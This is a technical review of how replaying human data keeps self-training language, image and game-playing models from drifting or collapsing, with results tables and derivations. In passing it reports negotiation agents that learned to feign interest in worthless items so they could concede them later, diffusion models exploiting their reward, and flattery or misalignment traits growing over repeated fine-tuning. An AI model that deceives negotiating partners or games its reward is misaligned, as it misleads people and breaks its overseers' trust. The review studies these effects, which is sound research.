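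Human examples can also be used in the prompt, without adding a training loss. Yu and colleagues asked models to invent new tasks and measured the variety of those tasks with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. With no examples, the highest score among four models was 12.0. The best method of prompting with a pool of 175 existing instructions scored 29.1, higher than the pool's own 20.0. The examples widened the range of tasks, but the experiment did not test whether the answers stayed close to human writing.

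### Dialogue agents that kept practising human conversation

Researchers used replay to train dialogue agents before today's large language models existed. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items. The researchers trained a small recurrent network to imitate the dialogues, then improved it by RL, with the points it won as the reward.

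Lewis et al. (2017) took two measures to keep their negotiation model's language human during self-training. The model negotiated against a frozen copy of itself, because updating both copies made their language diverge from English. After every four RL updates, they also made one supervised update on 16 human examples. Over 4,086 simulated conversations, the supervised updates used about 16,000 examples, or roughly one and a half passes over the training dialogues.

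| Measure | Supervised training only | With RL and replay |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human test dialogues | 5.47 | 5.86 |
| Average points against the supervised model (own / opponent's) | 5.4 / 5.5 | 7.1 / 4.2 |
| Average points against people (own / opponent's) | 4.7 / 5.8 | 4.3 / 5.0 |
| Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 67.3% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average supervised loss per token, so the forward KL from human dialogue rose by ln(5.86/5.47), or about 0.07 nats per token. No system in the comparison used RL without the supervised updates, so the table does not show how much of the stability came from replay and how much from the frozen partner.

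The RL model won many more points against its frozen partner but slightly fewer against people. Models trained or run to maximise points tended to repeat the same demand, and people often walked away without a deal. Some feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later, although the people in the training dialogues were generally honest. Most of the new sentences were fluent English. Replay had helped to keep the models' wording human but not their behaviour, since a model can make a deceptive offer in ordinary sentences.

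#### When to supervise and when to self-play

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared ways of ordering supervised and self-play updates. In one game, a speaker used an artificial language to describe an object with six properties, and a listener had to reconstruct the object. In the other, the speaker described a photograph in English, and the listener had to pick it out of ten. They then tested the listener with an expert speaker of the target language.

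Supervised training on all the examples before self-play worked better than starting with self-play. A small version of the object game, in which the examples covered only four of the words, shows why. When supervision came first, self-play gave sensible meanings to the other words, because the players can only win if different words mean different things. When self-play came first, supervision corrected the four words but left several words with the same meaning. In a harder test, Lowe and colleagues started the self-play-first method with 50 populations whose languages had exactly the right structure. It still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy.

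In the photograph game, alternating between supervision on human examples and self-play did much better than switching once from supervision to self-play. Periods of self-play usually lowered the score with English speakers, and the supervised periods that followed raised it again, with a net gain over time. This is direct evidence for replaying human data instead of using it only at the start. However, the networks were small, with a vocabulary of 100 words, and the alternating schedules differed so little that Lowe and colleagues doubted their ranking would hold elsewhere.

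#### A late collapse

Replay can also fail suddenly after working for a long time. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. The training score depended only on the German, so the intermediate English could drift. They added a supervised loss on the original human translations, with weight α.

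The English stayed good for about 150,000 steps and then reproducibly collapsed. A larger α only delayed the collapse and lowered the score for the German. Early in training, the gradients of the task loss and the replay loss were unrelated on average, but at the collapse they began to point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the human data, which came from a general translation corpus, and the task, which used image captions. They say the exact mechanism is unclear.

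An earlier method, from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), uses human data only to train the initial model. In each round, a copy of the model trains on the task and writes new examples, and the original model learns to imitate them. Lu and colleagues found that this avoided the collapse but gave human translations a lower probability than replay did. They got the best English by combining the two methods, applying the replay loss only while the copy trained on the task. Mixing human sentences into the copy's examples was unstable, and the results depended heavily on the proportion of human sentences.

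InstructGPT's test scores also slipped when OpenAI doubled the length of a PPO-ptx run, so a short experiment may overstate how well replay will work in a long self-training loop.

### SPIN: dataset answers as the preferred side

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use stored answers in a different way. Their method, SPIN, starts from an SFT model and the dataset that trained it. Each round goes as follows:

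1. The current model, π_t, answers the prompts in the dataset.
2. The program pairs each dataset answer with the model's own answer. The dataset answer is always the preferred one and the model's answer the rejected one.
3. The model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. The reference is π_t, and the coefficient is called λ instead of β.
4. The trained model, π_(t+1), generates the answers for the next round and becomes its reference.

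The method needs no reward model, checker or judge. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, swapping the two answers in each pair makes no difference on average. Chen and colleagues prove that no change to the model can then lower the loss.

The exact optimum of one round is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [h(y)/π_t(y)]^(1/λ)

with h for the distribution of dataset answers. An answer becomes more likely if the dataset gives it more often than the model does. Resetting the reference in reward-based RL compounds the pressure toward high scores, but in SPIN the pressure disappears as the model approaches the data. The reference changes every round while the target stays fixed.

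λ determines how far one round of training moves the model. Suppose 60% of the answers in the dataset are A and 40% are B, and the model currently answers A 80% of the time.

| λ | Probability of A after one round at the exact optimum |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% |

At λ = 1, one round reaches the target. Below 0.5, each round would overshoot the target by more than the error it started with, so the model would move further away every time. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the last, yet the model improved steadily, so their training must have stopped well short of the optimum. Their theorem shows that further training brings no gain once the model matches the data, but it does not show that repeated rounds will make the model match.

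#### Results and the ceiling

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral-7B, with 50,000 prompts. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks.

| Training | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | – |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | −0.91 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | +2.66 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | +1.32 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | +0.85 |
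| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | +0.19 |

Another pass over the same data lowered the score, so the dataset answers helped more when the model also trained against its own answers. Most of the gain came from school maths (26.8 to 39.0) and TruthfulQA (43.7 to 54.9). The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly from 60.9 to 60.0. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, including less than 6 hours to generate the answers.

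The shrinking gains fit the theory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits the model's performance. The training loop optimizes the model to match the dataset, so this method is unsuitable for tasks where the developer wants better answers than the dataset contains.

#### Who wrote the dataset

Chen and colleagues describe their data as human-annotated, but the answers came from UltraChat, and they say its dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced UltraChat, explains that one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another wrote the replies.

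In one example, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel, and the dataset answer begins with a typical chatbot statement that it has no access to current data. After one round, the model began its answer in much the same way. The experiment therefore shows a model moving towards ChatGPT's way of answering, which was also the limit of how far it could improve. The mathematics would be the same with human answers, but these results do not show how well that would work.

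### Stored solutions inside reinforcement learning

Developers who have an automatic checker can treat a stored solution as one more of the model's attempts at a problem. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called LUFFY that does this. For each maths problem, LUFFY groups one stored solution with seven that the model has just written. Correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0. As in GRPO, each solution's effect on training depends on its score minus the group average.

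| Model's own solutions | Stored solution | Correct own solutions | Wrong own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven wrong | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| Four correct | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| All seven correct | 0 | 0 | – |

The stored solution has the most effect when the model cannot solve the problem and none when it always can. This helps the model learn from hard problems. Llama 3.1 8B made no progress on them with ordinary RL, presumably because a group of attempts that all fail gives no training signal, but it did learn with LUFFY. However, the design is a weak anchor because it has no effect on problems the model always solves, no matter how strange its reasoning has become.

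Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty. They tested it on six maths benchmarks and on three sets of science and general questions.

| Training | Maths | Science and general | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 | – |
| RL on its own solutions | 45.5 | 57.3 | – |
| SFT on stored solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
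| RL plus a supervised loss on stored solutions | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |

The fifth row shows the classic form of replay, which did worse than RL alone on both measures. Yan and colleagues attribute its heavy compute use to very long answers, which the model learned to write by imitating the stored ones too rigidly. LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher than RL alone in maths and 0.5 points higher on the other questions.

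DeepSeek-R1 wrote all of the stored solutions, and the researchers removed those that failed the checker. Early in training, the model's answers became closer in length to DeepSeek-R1's. Replay pulls a model towards whatever the buffer contains. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with heavy RL, so its solutions may already differ somewhat from human writing.

#### Which tokens to learn from

LUFFY and CHORD also change how much each stored token counts. CHORD comes from *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), which found that adding expert data to RL with a fixed weight did not work well. Adjusting the weight according to the reward worked but needed heavy tuning. CHORD therefore multiplies each token's supervised loss by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. With this change, a complicated schedule for the overall weight was no longer essential.

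In LUFFY, the basic RL update also contains the factor p, so it mostly reinforces stored tokens that are already fairly likely under the model. Yan and colleagues found that the model's choices became less varied much faster than in ordinary RL. They corrected this by replacing p in the objective with p/(p + 0.1), which gives rare tokens more weight. For a LUFFY solution with an advantage of 1, the table compares how strongly each rule raises a stored token's score inside the network.

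| Model's probability for the stored token | Supervised loss | LUFFY, uncorrected | LUFFY, corrected | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both methods greatly weaken the training signal on tokens the model finds very unlikely, although LUFFY's correction restores some of it. This can make learning from an unfamiliar expert more stable. It is a drawback when the demonstrations are meant to prevent drift, because a once-normal token becoming unlikely is a sign of drift, whereas the plain supervised loss gives such tokens the strongest signal.

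### Training on data in image and video models

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA and their co-authors, tests replay as a defense against reward exploitation in diffusion models, which create an image or video by removing random noise over many steps. The reward models in this field learn from human preferences and are accurate only for images similar to real ones.

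NVIDIA argues that a reverse-KL penalty fails where it is most needed. RL can push the model's samples far from any real image, and the reference model is unreliable on such samples because it had almost no training on them. In one experiment, a much larger KL coefficient kept the divergence stable throughout training, but videos from later checkpoints still had unrealistic noise textures. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument about language models that stay close to an imperfect imitation of people.

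DDRL replaces the reverse-KL penalty towards a reference model with a forward KL towards the data. In practice, it adds the standard diffusion training loss on stored images or videos to the RL objective. This loss does not depend on samples the model generates while exploiting the reward, and the developer no longer needs to keep a copy of the reference model. In theory, the optimum is the data distribution reweighted by the reward. A reverse-KL penalty has a similar optimum, with the reference model in place of the data. The practical version omits some terms of the exact objective, so the proof applies only approximately.

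The researchers tested DDRL on video models with 2 and 14 billion parameters and on an image model rewarded for rendering text correctly. They report that it earned higher rewards than the competing methods, showed fewer signs of exploitation and was preferred most by human voters who did not know which model had made each sample. The project used more than a million GPU-hours. DDRL can also use synthetic data that the reference model generates in advance, which anchors the model to the reference instead of to real images.

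PPO-ptx also adds a loss on data, but it still needed its KL penalty. Yan and colleagues ran the closest language-model test of DDRL's design, combining RL with a supervised loss on stored solutions, and it did worse than RL alone. The data may explain the difference, because the stored solutions came from a stronger model with a very different style, and the supervised loss moved the model away from its original behavior. DDRL can replay the data that originally trained the model, in which case its loss mainly has to preserve that behavior.

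## How much human data keeps repeated self-training stable

Most studies of replay kept the amount of stored data fixed, so they do not show how much is enough. Researchers have examined that question in a simpler setting without a scorer, where each generation of a model trains on text written by the previous generation, either alone or together with the original data. This setting separates copying errors from scoring errors, which occur together in a real self-training loop. The resulting damage is usually called model collapse, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

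### A chain with no human data

Copying from a finite sample loses rare answers. If people give an answer once in 1,000 times and a model trains on 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include it. A model that reproduces its training data exactly would never give that answer, and neither would any later model trained on its output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that such a chain always ends with a single answer. The chance that a given answer is the one left equals its original share, so an answer that people give 1% of the time has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

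They prove a similar result for normal distributions, whose spread shrinks to zero over the generations. Sampling noise alone shrinks it slowly. With 100 samples per generation, the expected standard deviation falls by about 0.25% per generation and takes about 275 generations to halve. With 10,000 samples, halving takes about 28,000 generations. Damage that appears within ten generations must therefore come mostly from other errors, such as the limits of the network and the training procedure.

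Shumailov and colleagues tested language models with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text:

1. They fine-tuned the model on the real text.
2. They cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The generation method, beam search, keeps the five most likely continuations at every step.
3. They fine-tuned the next generation on these continuations, starting from a pretrained model, and repeated the process.

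When later rounds of training included no original text, perplexity on real test text rose from 20 to 28, about 0.34 nats per token. The paper also gives the first model's average perplexity as 34, so the change is more informative than the absolute values. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 0 model wrote about Revival architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition doubled the perplexity.

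A second version included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and its performance fell only slightly. However, it also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human text. Both versions used some human writing, because their prompts came from the original articles.

Even 10% human data could help, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and each generation trains on 1,000 samples, of which 100 are new samples from people. Any departure from the even split then shrinks by a tenth per generation on average, while sampling adds new noise. Each answer's share fluctuates around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points, no matter how many generations follow. Without the human samples, the model eventually gives only one of the two answers.

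### Replacing or accumulating data

In the chain above, new data replaced old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this replacement with accumulation, in which each generation trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier generation.

They analysed a chain of linear regressions. The real data are T examples with d inputs each, and each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². A model fitted to them has an expected error of

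σ² · d / (T − d − 1)

which is 0.1σ² for 10 inputs and 111 examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the next generation.

Let e₁ be the error that noise in the real labels causes in the first model, and e₂ the error from the noise in the next set of labels. If the synthetic labels replace the real ones, the second model's error is e₁ + e₂, and every later generation adds another term of the same size. If the synthetic labels are added to the real ones instead, half of the second model's data is real, with error e₁, and half is synthetic, with error e₁ + e₂, so the model's error is the average, e₁ + e₂/2. The third model's error is e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Because the noise terms are independent, the expected squared error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645.

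The table shows each error as a multiple of the first generation's error. In the middle column, the newest model generates the entire dataset, but the dataset grows as fast as it would under accumulation.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

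When each generation's data replace the last, more synthetic data slows the growth in error but does not stop it. If the data accumulate instead, the error stays bounded, even though the real share falls to 10% by generation 10 and 1% by generation 100. Synthetic data from early generations remain useful because the models that wrote them were still close to the truth. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression.

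#### The test on language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, in nats per token.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 4, growing synthetic dataset | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
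| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often than its own probabilities imply. This more than tripled the final loss under replacement but made almost no difference under accumulation. Beam search also favours likely text, so the generation method probably accounts for part of the degradation in the Wikipedia experiment too.

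The loss under accumulation fell below the first generation's, although the regression theory predicts a small rise. This may be because the later models were trained on more data and therefore for more steps. In a separate experiment on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated images.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories. The experiment therefore supports keeping the original data, whatever its source, but does not measure how close a model stays to human writing.

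### How large the real share must be

Accumulation needs ever more storage and training. A developer could instead keep the real dataset and add only the latest model's output. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied this arrangement. Each round uses n real examples and λn synthetic ones and continues from the current weights. They prove that a model that starts close enough to the best one real data could give returns to it if

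λ · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model of the chosen kind, α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that best model, and L measures how much this sharpness varies between examples. The network must be able to imitate the data well, the starting model must be good, and real data must make up a large enough share of the training data in each round.

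| Lε/α | Largest λ | Smallest real share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect imitation is possible) | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Approaching 1, the limit of the theorem | 0.25 | 80% |

The condition is sufficient for stability, but Bertrand and colleagues do not show that it is necessary. It is far stricter than needed in simple cases, such as a model that only has to learn an average. Each round's estimate is a weighted mix of the real average and the previous estimate, so the error shrinks by a factor of λ/(1 + λ). With 10% real data, λ is 9 and the factor is 0.9, so training is stable even though the real share is far below two thirds.

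The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. With finite data, a second theorem guarantees that the model stays within a certain distance of the best one, but not that it returns to it. In both cases, developers can reuse the same dataset every round.

Experiments with image generators broadly agreed with the theory. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, one diffusion model stayed stable at every mixture up to equal parts real and synthetic. On 70,000 images of faces, the same kind of model was stable only when λ was below 0.5. Every model diverged when trained only on synthetic images. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a simple statistical model of language. That model always collapses when trained on synthetic data alone, and it avoids collapse on mixed data only if the amount of synthetic data is limited.

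#### When 1% of synthetic data is too much

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) appears to contradict all of this, concluding that as little as 1% synthetic data in a dataset can cause collapse and that mixing in real data does not fix it.

By collapse, they mean that the error stops falling as the dataset grows, not that it rises from one generation to the next. Their model is a single regression on one mixture of real and synthetic data. In the synthetic part, the relationship between inputs and labels differs from the real one by a random amount δ with covariance Δ. When data are plentiful, the mixture adds about

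p₂² · tr Δ

to the error, where p₂ is the synthetic share and tr Δ is the expected squared size of δ. The reason is that a fit to the mixture learns an average of the two relationships, which is off by p₂ · δ.

When synthetic data makes up 50% of the training set, the extra error is a quarter of what purely synthetic data would cause. At 10% it is a hundredth, and at 1% a ten-thousandth. If δ is as large as the label noise (tr Δ = σ²), the extra error from a 1% synthetic share starts to dominate the total only at about 10,000 examples per input. A 1% share does keep the error from reaching zero, but a developer would need an enormous dataset to notice.

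The papers disagree mainly about what happens to the difference δ as the data grow. In the regression chain of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the synthetic labels are wrong only because of sampling noise, which shrinks when each generation has more examples. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that δ stays fixed however large the dataset becomes. Their assumption suits a self-training loop whose scorer has a systematic preference, such as for long answers, because collecting more outputs does not remove that preference.

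Large-scale evidence supports a middle position, at least for one round. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing rephrased natural text with the originals makes validation loss fall faster. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often hurt performance, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural data. A rephrased document still contains what a person wrote, so its δ is presumably smaller.

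### Weighting real against synthetic data

A developer who knows which examples are real can give them more weight in the loss. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) looked for the best weight when the only data available in each round are a new batch of real data and a synthetic batch from the previous model.

Estimating an average shows how the trade-off works. Let s be the error of an estimate from one real batch, V the long-run error of the chain, w the weight on real data, and k the number of synthetic examples per real one. Each new estimate combines a real batch with error s and a synthetic batch with error V + s/k, so in the long run

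V = w² · s + (1 − w)² · (V + s/k)

Solving for V and minimising it gives k · w² = 1 − w. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data (k = 1), the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He and colleagues report the same value. The table compares the best weight with unweighted mixing, in which every example counts equally.

| Synthetic examples per real one | Unweighted: weight on real data | Error, relative to one real batch | Best weight on real data | Error, relative to one real batch |
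|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Weighting matters little when there are equal amounts of human and synthetic data, but it matters a lot when synthetic data dominate. He and colleagues prove that unweighted mixing can then be arbitrarily inefficient. A self-training loop that generates millions of answers and replays a few thousand human ones should therefore give each human answer much more weight than each generated one.

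The synthetic data help here because the previous model retains information from real batches that the developer no longer has. With one fixed real dataset, this benefit disappears. He and colleagues compare that case to bootstrapping, a statistical method that resamples the same data and so cannot add information the original sample lacked. Replaying the same human answers in every round can therefore keep the model from getting worse, but training it repeatedly on its own output cannot make it better than those answers allow.

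The optimal weight also assumes that errors in the synthetic batch are random. If they are systematic, as in *Strong Model Collapse*, the best weight on real data would be higher. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that in this case reweighting removes the extra error only if the share of synthetic data approaches zero.

### Drift measured over repeated fine-tuning

Theory and experiments on small models suggest that a chain of models trained without real data should degrade quickly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found less drift in newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They tested whether seven personality traits, including flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and general misalignment, grow stronger when models train on each other's output.

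In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about everyday dilemmas, and its answers became the training data for the next cycle. Each cycle started again from the initial model, so only the text carried over between cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

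Most traits persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 generated answers per cycle, one trait, a mystical and effusive tone, stayed about constant. With enough data, it lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. When models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials (4%).

The exceptions were hard to reproduce. The superstitious trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle had 30 or 40 answers, but it nearly vanished with 26 seed examples. Roe and colleagues repeated that run ten times with the same seed model and different random numbers, and the trait never grew. Flattery grew again in five of ten repeats. When traits did grow in this setting, the text usually became incoherent, and the superstitious model ended up repeating emojis.

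These results do not overturn the earlier ones. A trait score does not measure fit to human text, and *Break Step* found that lexical diversity fell in chains that also restarted from fresh weights. Restarting also helps keep the model close to human data, because the pretrained weights contain what it learned from human writing. A trait that the initial model lacked fades when a small sample transmits it imperfectly. The researchers mixed in no human data, and the seed examples also came from a language model. Each trait had only 12 test questions, and the datasets were much smaller than those used in commercial training.

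#### Preference training that keeps building on itself

Amplification was reliable in only one setting, where the researchers used DPO, continued training from the previous cycle's weights, and always preferred the latest model's answers to the initial model's. The trait often kept growing until it saturated. Coherence scores stayed fairly high, but sentences became much shorter.

The closed-form optimum explains the growth. If the preferred answers come from π_t, the rejected ones from the initial model π₀, and the reference is π_t, the best model after one cycle is

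π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [π_t(y)/π₀(y)]^(1/β)

Suppose the seed model has twice the initial model's odds of giving a superstitious answer. At β = 1, the exact optimum has four times the initial odds after one cycle, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. If each cycle starts from π₀ and uses it as the reference, the odds stay at twice the original. A smaller β would amplify the trait even with restarts, but Roe and colleagues saw growth with restarts in only one configuration, and it stopped after the second cycle. Their training probably ended well before the optimum.

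SPIN behaves in the opposite way, because its preferred answers come from a fixed dataset and the pressure to change fades as the model approaches that data. Roe and colleagues suggest adding supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset to the DPO loop, since DPO's KL penalty may not prevent slow changes in behaviour. They have not tested this addition.

### What changes when a score selects the data

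Unlike plain recursion, filtering adds new information about the task, because each accepted answer has passed a test that the model's own probabilities could not supply. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* compares filters over five rounds. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems, and training continued from the previous round's weights. The strictest filter also recomputed the arithmetic in each solution and looked for contradictions between steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent on new problems of the same kind and on MATH-500, a harder set that the model did not train on.

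| Solutions kept | Share kept in round 1 | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 45.5 |
| One at random per problem | 12.5% | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Correct final answer | 78% | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| Most common answer | 80% | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 48.0 |
| Correct answer and sound steps | 52% | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 51.2 |

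Without a filter, the loop degraded much as the chains without a scorer did. With the answer check, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Choosing the most common answer worked almost as well without an answer key. In the first round, the unfiltered run had only about a sixth as much training data as the run with the answer check, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

About a third of the solutions with correct answers failed the stricter tests. They had passed the answer check, so the next model learned from their faulty steps. The stricter filter can also miss errors, because a solution passes the arithmetic test automatically if it has no equation the program can read.

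Other self-training loops level off similarly. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers selected without an answer key. Its average maths score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds brought little or no improvement. They suspect this was because noise accumulated in the selected answers.

Language models that judge open-ended text can choose the better answer less often than chance. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples designed to expose bias toward length, formatting or tone. Without a written scoring guide, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 36% of the time and GPT-5.1 54%. With a guide, both reached 75%. On such examples, a self-training loop that used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge without the guide would train on the wrong answer more often than the right one.

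#### What a human share does to a scored loop

Neither experiment varied the amount of human data, but a simple model shows what to expect. Suppose selection moves the average output by the same amount, δ, in every round, and the next language model learns the average of its training data. In each round, a fixed share p of that data is selected outputs and the rest is human examples. If the language model's distance from the human average is x, its distance after the next round is p · (x + δ). Over repeated rounds, the distance settles at δ · p/(1 − p).

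| Human share | Distance after 10 rounds | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10δ | none |
| 10% | 5.9δ | 9δ |
| 50% | 1.0δ | 1δ |
| 90% | 0.11δ | 0.11δ |

A 10% share of human data can keep a model stable when it trains on its own unscored outputs. If the outputs are selected by score, the same share still lets the model move 9δ away from the human data, where δ is the shift from one round of selection. Human data limits improvement and error in the same proportion. If 80% of δ is better reasoning and 20% is a tendency toward long answers, raising the human share from 10% to 50% cuts the unwanted shift from 1.8δ to 0.2δ, but it also cuts the improvement from 7.2δ to 0.8δ.

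## Self-play anchored to human play in games and driving

Games allow a more direct test of how an anchor helps or hurts performance. The rules produce an exact score, and researchers can put an agent trained with human data and one trained without it in the same game, or have both play with people. In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, so self-play is a self-training loop. The agents here choose moves or steering actions instead of words, and their rewards come from game rules or a driving simulator.

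### Cloning people, then penalising distance

For most anchored agents, developers first train a policy to predict human moves. This is called behavioural cloning and is the same method as supervised fine-tuning. The developers freeze the resulting policy and use it as the reference, ρ. The agent then maximises its score minus λ times its KL divergence from ρ, where λ has the same role as β. The penalty can apply during self-play training or during search, when the agent examines possible moves before each turn.

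Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search method of this kind called piKL. They designed it for games in which several players move at once, so that the value of a move depends on what the others do. piKL simulates the turn many times. In simulation t, each player draws a move a from

π_t(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ · ln ρ(a)] / (κ + λ) }

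where Q(a) is the average payoff that a would have earned against the others' moves so far, and κ is a number that shrinks towards zero as the simulations continue. Once κ is negligible, the formula becomes ρ(a) · exp[Q(a)/λ], rescaled to sum to 1. This is the familiar optimum of KL-penalised RL, except that Q itself depends on other players who carry the same penalty.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B's average payoff is 0.35 and A's is 0.30.

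| λ | Probability of the better move, B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

With a large λ, the agent plays like the clone, and with a small one it maximises its payoff. At values in between, it departs from human habit only where it expects to gain enough.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by self-play, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which already includes a similar pull towards a network's first guess. Jacob and colleagues used clones of human players as that network and varied the strength of the pull. The clone of chess players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Search raised this to 54.3% with a moderately strong pull and lowered it to 52.4% with a weak one. The corresponding figures for Go were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. At some settings, the search won more than 90% of games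 against the plain clone and still predicted people's moves better. A little search makes an agent both stronger and more human because strong players plan ahead too.

### Go without human games

DeepMind's first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from the moves of human experts before it improved by self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began with random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that it beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), AlphaGo Zero did this after three days of training and created new moves. The match compared two complete programs, so it does not isolate the effect of the human games, but it shows that a program can become superhuman without them.

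Two features of Go let programs master it without human data. First, it is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a minimax strategy exists for such games. In a balanced game, a player who follows it does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With enough computing power, sound self-play methods find such a strategy without having to predict how people play. Second, the score measures exactly what the designers want, which is winning, so there is no gap between proxy and true reward for a penalty to guard against. In 2025, *Superhuman AI for Stratego using self-play reinforcement learning and test-time search* added Stratego to the board games that programs have mastered without human data.

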